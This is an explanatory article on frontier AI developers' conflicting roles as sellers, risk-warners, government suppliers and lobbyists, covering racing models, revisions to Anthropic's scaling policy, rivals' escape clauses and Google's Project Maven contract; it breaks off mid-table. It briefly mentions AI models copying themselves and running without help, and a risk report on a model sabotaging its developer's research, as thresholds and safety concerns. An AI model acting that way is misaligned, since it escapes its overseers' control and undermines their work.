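# Conflicting incentives of frontier AI developers: selling models, warning of catastrophe and working with governments

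## The companies, their four roles and why the roles conflict

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell their models or build them into products that earn money in other ways. Leaders of several of these companies have also said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass harm through misuse (weapons, cyberattacks) or through systems that act outside human control. The same companies supply governments, including armed forces, and lobby on laws that would regulate them. Since 2018 these activities have repeatedly conflicted, over military contracts, promises to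 pause development and bills in California and Washington.

### Who the developers are and who pays for them

A delay costs a company more when new models are all it has to sell. Google and Meta pay for AI largely from older businesses, mainly advertising, but even they now seek outside money. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). By October Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed on the stock market in June 2026.

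OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It now sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and access to its models, and relies on investors for much of the rest of its funding. It removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, came out in October 2026 and gives an unusually full picture of a developer's finances. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most customers pay based on usage, and the five largest account for about a quarter of revenue.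 More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a developer with sales like these held back new models for half a year, it would put much of its income at risk, unless its rivals held back too.

Anthropic also has to pay for computing regardless of how much it sells. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak equates to nearly thirteen years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Some of that money goes to competitors. Google and Amazon rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it and resell its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI.

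Anthropic is nonetheless well funded. Most of its reported $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes; its operating loss was $693 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the prospectus, counted about $131 billion in hand. In November the company's IPO raised another $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day trading began that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But the new shareholders had just bought in at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which depends on growth that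 a long pause would interrupt.

### Four roles and the conflicts between them

As a seller, a developer earns money when people and businesses use its models. As a source of warnings, it tells the public, legislators and investors that those models or their successors could do great harm. As a government supplier, it provides models to public agencies and armed forces, above all the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). As a policy actor, it testifies, publishes proposals and lobbies on AI law. OpenAI combined research with policy work well before it had a sizeable product. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Clark (2018), then at the company, listed public policy work among its contributions, alongside new algorithms and safety research. By June 2026, the company had a formal public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026).

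Each pair of roles contains a conflict. Selling conflicts with warning because a warning that buyers believe may put them off, and acting on the warning means withholding a product. A warning also promotes the product as powerful, which gives outsiders a reason to discount it. Selling to the public conflicts with supplying governments when staff or private customers object to military work, or when a government wants a model without the supplier's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do) and threatens the rest of the company's business to get it. Selling conflicts with lobbying because a developer has a stake in every rule it advises on and does best under rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

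Warning about AI's dangers conflicts with supplying armed forces, because a military customer may want exactly the uses for which a developer calls its models too unreliable. Warnings also complicate lobbying. A grave danger is an argument for a strict law, so a company that warns of catastrophe and then fights a strict bill makes its warnings harder to believe. If it backs the bill, it invites the charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the regulated industry for its own benefit. Government contracts create another conflict. A government can use them to reward or punish a supplier, so the supplier has reason to soften its criticism of government policy, and officials who depend on a model have reason to be lenient with its maker.

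Several of these conflicts appear together in Anthropic's prospectus. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. The company also concedes in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because issuers list risks partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly while trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

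### Why cautious people build what they fear

People who think a technology may be disastrous usually stay away from it, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build AI. They reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whether or not cautious people took part, and that those who built the leading systems would have the most influence over how safe those systems were. They concluded that cautious people should be among the builders.

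OpenAI set out a version of this in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To avoid a race between cautious developers, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside body to decide whether a rival qualified, so the promise depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

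OpenAI later cited the clause, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, one of several company structures that developers have adopted to resist commercial pressure. The promise to stand down for a rival is missing from the newer *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published as OpenAI's chief executive. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. That is a weaker commitment, though OpenAI has left the Charter on its website.

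Anthropic's founders added a scientific argument, and the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives three reasons why safety research needs frontier models. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help people judge their answers. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research at first, and deployed it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also announced plans to develop models beyond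 a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, an early form of what developers now call safety frameworks. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, the company called the whole enterprise "a calculated bet".

The bet depends on AI "coming regardless". If a cautious company's entry makes its rivals hurry, the company is partly causing what it treats as inevitable. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the document, raised this objection, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "nontrivially accelerating AI hype and progress" through their race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, alleging that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models. It says they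 later released models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that the company described as advancing the frontier. This critic's account of what people understood from private conversations is hard to check, but the change in behaviour is easier to see because Anthropic now competes for the lead.

On 30 May 2023 the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and two co-founders of xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. The statement commits nobody to anything, but it shows that these executives were willing to warn the public of an extinction risk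 from the technology they were selling, and it makes it difficult for them to say later that nobody had foreseen one.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Ten years earlier, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had put the worry about racing into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance fixes each team's capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

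A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no team can gain by changing only its choice.

Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk of ε in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

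s = μ / (e × n),

with a ceiling of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher μ means more, because skill then counts for so much that skimping on precautions buys little.

The result changes when every team can see every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a smaller lead means less safety. The present market looks more like a race with a narrow lead. Yeni Şafak observed that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long, and the research institute Epoch AI puts freely downloadable models only about four months behind.

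With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the danger here, and more teams and more information usually do too. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams then skimp on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors. At low enmity, full information can also be safer than private information, as the rows for enmity 0.5 show.

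The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one finish line, and teams that all want the same things to the same degree. The last assumption leaves out the founding argument, which is about a team that cares more about safety than the others do. Under the model's scoring rule, such a team, if it insisted on complete safety against a rival at s = 0.5, would win only with a capability lead of more than 0.5. A cautious team therefore has its own reason to race, because it needs a lead to win while staying cautious. In the model's terms, the clause in OpenAI's Charter reads as a promise to set e to zero towards one kind of rival.

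### Two companies and one decision

An invented example with two companies illustrates the pressure. Each has a new model and must either hold it back or release it. If both hold or both release, each earns 6. If only one releases, it earns 10 as first mover and the other earns 2. Every release also carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each company 30, through lost trust, lawsuits or a clampdown on the whole industry. Each release therefore costs each company an expected 3, whichever company made it. In each cell below, company A's result comes first.

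| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A releases** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds, A gets 6 by holding and 7 by releasing. If B releases, A gets −1 by holding and 0 by releasing. Releasing is better by 1 in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 0, although both would have got 6 by holding. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither company has to be reckless or dishonest to end up there, and both may sincerely prefer that everyone wait.

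A penalty of 2 on any release reverses the result. If the rival holds, releasing now yields 5 and holding yields 6. If the rival releases, releasing yields −2 and holding yields −1. Holding is better whatever the rival does, so both companies hold and neither incurs the penalty. Companies in this position could rationally ask a government to regulate them.

These figures leave out harm to the public. An accident that costs each company 30 might cost everyone else 3,000 without changing any number in the table, so the best outcome for the two companies may not be the best for society. If all the damage fell on other people, the companies would earn 6 each whether they both released or both held, and they would have no shared interest in restraint, however large the damage. The law only partly closes the gap between the companies' losses and the public's, because a court cannot collect more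 from a company than it has.

### When trust is enough

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that competition can reduce spending on safety, but doubt that companies must be stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argue that companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, and that treating firms as pure profit-seekers is a worst-case assumption that can become self-fulfilling.

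Their test for cooperation uses p, the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. In the example above, a company that holds can expect 6p − (1 − p), or 7p − 1, while a company that releases can expect 7p. Holding is worse by 1 whatever p is, so more trust in the rival doesn't help. If the safety gained when both hold is also worth 2 to each company, mutual holding is worth 8 to each, and a company that holds can expect 9p − 1. That is more than 7p when p is above one half. If the shared safety is worth 4, p only has to be above one quarter.

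A game with this structure is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each player wants to cooperate if the other does, so the danger is mistrust. Askell and colleagues point out that every change in payoffs and expectations that would solve a Prisoner's Dilemma also solves a Stag Hunt, while some remedies, such as assurance, work only in a Stag Hunt. Companies can assure each other by doing safety research together, explaining their release decisions, letting outsiders inspect their systems and opening up step by step, so that nobody has to risk much at once. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that stops cooperating can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues cite the Charter's promise to assist a rival as one example of a step against racing.

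They acknowledge that being first may matter less than racing companies suppose, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The pressure would then be weaker than the example implies. They also note complications that make cooperation harder. Safety comes in degrees, so a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has kept an agreement, and close competition raises the reward for breaking one. Some forms of cooperation would also conflict with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.

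It is also unclear which game the real companies are playing. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic holds that slowing down has to happen across the industry. A company would take that position in a Stag Hunt if it lacked assurance that the others would slow down too, or in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it wanted credit for restraint without having to slow down.

Older industries offer some guidance on what assurance takes. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make the companies bear more of the cost of failure. They also compare two schemes of self-regulation in the United States. Responsible Care, in the chemicals industry, has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators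 inspect one another's plants. The difference may be due to the institute's agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can impose sanctions.

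## Promises to pause and how they were rewritten

In September 2023, before any regulator had bound it, Anthropic tried to bind itself with its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. In such a framework, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises to test for them, to have set safeguards in place once a model comes close, and to stop if those safeguards aren't ready. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, and the promise to stop had become much weaker.

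### The 2023 policy, step by step

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model caused directly and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that the US government uses for dangerous germs. A chess program or a language model from 2018 is at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, where a model may give out some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate mass harm, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

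Each level came with containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Anthropic had to have them in place before it trained a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. World-class experts should also test the model for dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get serious help from it.

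A model can become dangerous while it is still being trained, so Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. A model was meant to fail the tests at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that narrowly passed one test would be tested again before it became dangerous. If danger began at 600 units, for example, a model that passed at 99 would next be tested at 396. The scheme works only if researchers can tell how far a model is from the danger point, and a year later Anthropic conceded that nobody could do so with confidence.

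If a test triggered a warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic had to stop and find out whether the warning was false. If it was false, the company had to write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If it was real, the company first had to define the next level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff had to lock down the weights immediately, and senior managers had to consider deleting them.

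These steps rested on a general promise by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

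Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to existing models. Serving those models would protect the company less today, because it relies on new models and has computing commitments to meet. No outsider could enforce the promise. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to watch over the company's mission, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect.

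### Copies and escape clauses

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, this extended a version of Anthropic's pledge to most of the industry. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and decided whether it had reached them.

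OpenAI added an escape clause in April 2025. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability, including biology and chemistry, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

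Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for political disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews short. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it left open how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. He also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do at the Critical threshold.

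Google DeepMind had already written in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic also had an escape clause, well before the rewrite that made headlines. A footnote in the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers the case where a rival passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. If the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own models would add little to the danger. The 2023 footnote had ruled out almost exactly this argument. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

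### What Anthropic did at the thresholds

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the specified tests for autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models.

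Those are small failings, and Anthropic reported them itself. It responded mostly by loosening the rules. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. It also replaced preset tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic had sensible reasons for these changes, since rushing makes tests worse and a fixed list of tests goes out of date. But outsiders will find it harder to check an argument that a company makes to itself than a score on a test announced in advance.

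In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its policy required it to treat a model it could not clear as if the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success, achieved at reasonable cost to the company, and mentions no delay.

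Anthropic had changed two of the relevant rules shortly before. On 31 March 2025 it withdrew the promise to define each level before reaching the one below, so it could apply ASL-3 without having worked out the ASL-4 safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and it added two higher thresholds at the same time. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by extending an exemption for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights and that misuse by large numbers of users was the bigger danger. That may well be right, but the argument is less convincing because Anthropic made the change so late.

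A threshold for automated AI research proved harder to judge. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging Anthropic's own work. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from a model with misaligned goals were under control, but it would not have automatically triggered a pause.

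The policy made Anthropic build safeguards that it might otherwise have built later or not at all, but there is little sign that it ever slowed the company down. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation in which one developer pauses while the others continue "has not yet arisen".

### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, the same week the Pentagon was demanding that the company end its limits on military use. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the main provisions.

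| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or restrict release | Duty to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals with unsafe models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | Reason for separating company plans from industry recommendations |
| Future safeguards | Define each level before reaching the one below | Define them before training or deploying a model that needs them | No fixed lists of controls |
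| Regular reporting | Test results, where possible | Summaries when a model comes out | Risk report every three to six months |

The change matters most for the most capable models. The 2025 text required, at a minimum, that a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress have security able to stop states from stealing its weights. Version 3.0 lists that standard among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and systematic checks of how its models behave. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. It kept more of the old policy for less capable models, and still commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

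Anthropic introduced two new documents. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their makers intend). These goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it. The second, a Risk Report, covers every publicly released model and some that only staff use. In it, Anthropic must describe the remaining danger, including any it considers high in absolute terms, and explain why the benefits justify it. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in February 2026 that none of its models yet required such a review.

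An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving AI models that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, where safety is under the most pressure according to the models of racing in the previous section.

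### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were out by the time such studies finished. A company that is unsure of the danger would find it hard to persuade its rivals or a government to act.

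Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and federal policy now favoured competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. SL5 is a somewhat stricter standard than the argument requires, because Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4, one level lower, for its most dangerous category.

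Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company was founded on the same argument and now applied it to its own promise to pause. Anthropic said it had rejected the option of keeping the old wording and defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, because that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

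The press was less sympathetic. Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer called its article "The end of voluntary pauses". One obvious objection to the change is that Anthropic already had strong rivals when it called the pledge unilateral in 2023, so competition was no surprise. A promise to stop is also most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it ever had to stop. However, a promise that nobody expects a company to keep can do harm, because governments may rely on it and put off making rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises it would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

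Anthropic has revised the text four times since. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic says this clarified the policy without changing its substance, and it creates no duty to pause. Another April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, which strengthens oversight. In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need.

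The July edition also redefines the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly the main reason that the pace of progress has doubled. Doubling is a demanding standard. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed level, even if it believed that progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement. It acknowledged that this point "has proven difficult to operationalize".

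### Whether a conditional promise can restrain anyone

A promise that depends on what rivals do can sometimes restrain them better than an unconditional one. In the previous section's example of two companies, each earns 6 if both hold back a model and 0 if both release. A company that releases alone earns 7. If its rival has promised to hold back no matter what, the company can release and keep earning 7. If the rival has promised to hold back only as long as the company does, the company's earnings fall to 0 once the rival responds. Releasing first then earns more than holding back only if the company has the market to itself for more than six-sevenths of the period. Two cautious companies that can see what the other is doing could restrain each other in this way.

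Collective restraint gets harder as the number of companies grows. If each of ten developers has a 90% chance of holding back in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. One release, even by a developer that has promised nothing, is enough to trigger everyone else's escape clause. The industry's safeguards then tend towards those of its least careful developer, which is the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

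Anthropic's appendix has a related weakness. Suppose two companies are level and both have adopted it. Neither has a lead that would require it to delay. If both can show strong safeguards, each must match the other, but if neither can, neither has anything to match. Both companies would be keeping their promises in either case. This is the Stag Hunt described earlier, and the appendix helps only if something else persuades the companies to start out careful. Public risk reports could help persuade them, and Anthropic hopes that companies that demonstrate their precautions will avoid a race to the bottom.

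Companies can also avoid pausing by arguing about marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. If five companies have models that are equally useful to someone building a weapon, and that person needs only one, withdrawing any single model changes nothing. Each company can then truthfully say that its own contribution is close to zero, even though the five together create all of the danger. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk offers little protection against this argument, because by the same reasoning an adjustment hardly ever would. Anthropic has partly guarded against the problem. If such an argument plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

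In each of these frameworks, the company decides whether its rivals have met the condition. It has a commercial reason to find that they have, and often has little information to go on. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough and will have to use its best judgement. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Legislators have so far adopted a more modest part of this idea. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI now keeps a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause about rivals.

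## From bans on military work to Pentagon contracts, 2018 to 2025

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons and left that policy in place for more than six years. OpenAI and Meta also had rules against military use, and Anthropic restricted what government customers could do with Claude. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all four companies removed their rules or made exceptions to them. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

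### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help analysts cope with the video from the military's 1,100 drones. Google's software would detect and classify objects such as vehicles, and to a limited extent track them. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted to aim its strikes on the Islamic State better. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred the Pentagon from naming Google without Google's approval. The deal stayed secret until Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed it in March 2018.

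Google replied that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. About 3,000 employees answered in an open letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed in full. They accepted that Greene had ruled out a few direct uses, but wrote that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those purposes. Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but this did not change the employees' view. They also warned that the contract would hurt Google's ability to "compete for talent", which gave management a commercial reason to listen. Dozens of senior engineers signed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. In ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*,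 academics backed the staff and asked Google to renounce military technology altogether.

Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports internal emails in which Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the company's share at $15 million over eighteen months. Black expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, although she may have meant the whole programme's budget. She linked Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, for which it planned a ten-year, $10 billion contract. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google Cloud, was more worried and described the deal as "red meat to the media".

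On 1 June 2018 Greene told her division that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. By then more than 4,000 employees had signed the letter and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to people at the meeting cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, and the Pentagon continued Maven without it. Within a year The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, a young defence company.

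### What Google's principles ruled out

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list covered weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

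Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and Maven shows why that vagueness matters. Software that labels vehicles in a video injures nobody, and one could call analysis its principal purpose. But if officers then choose targets from the labels, the software arguably does directly facilitate injury, and Google alone decided which reading applied.

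### Four policies rewritten in thirteen months

The four companies changed their rules in different ways.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
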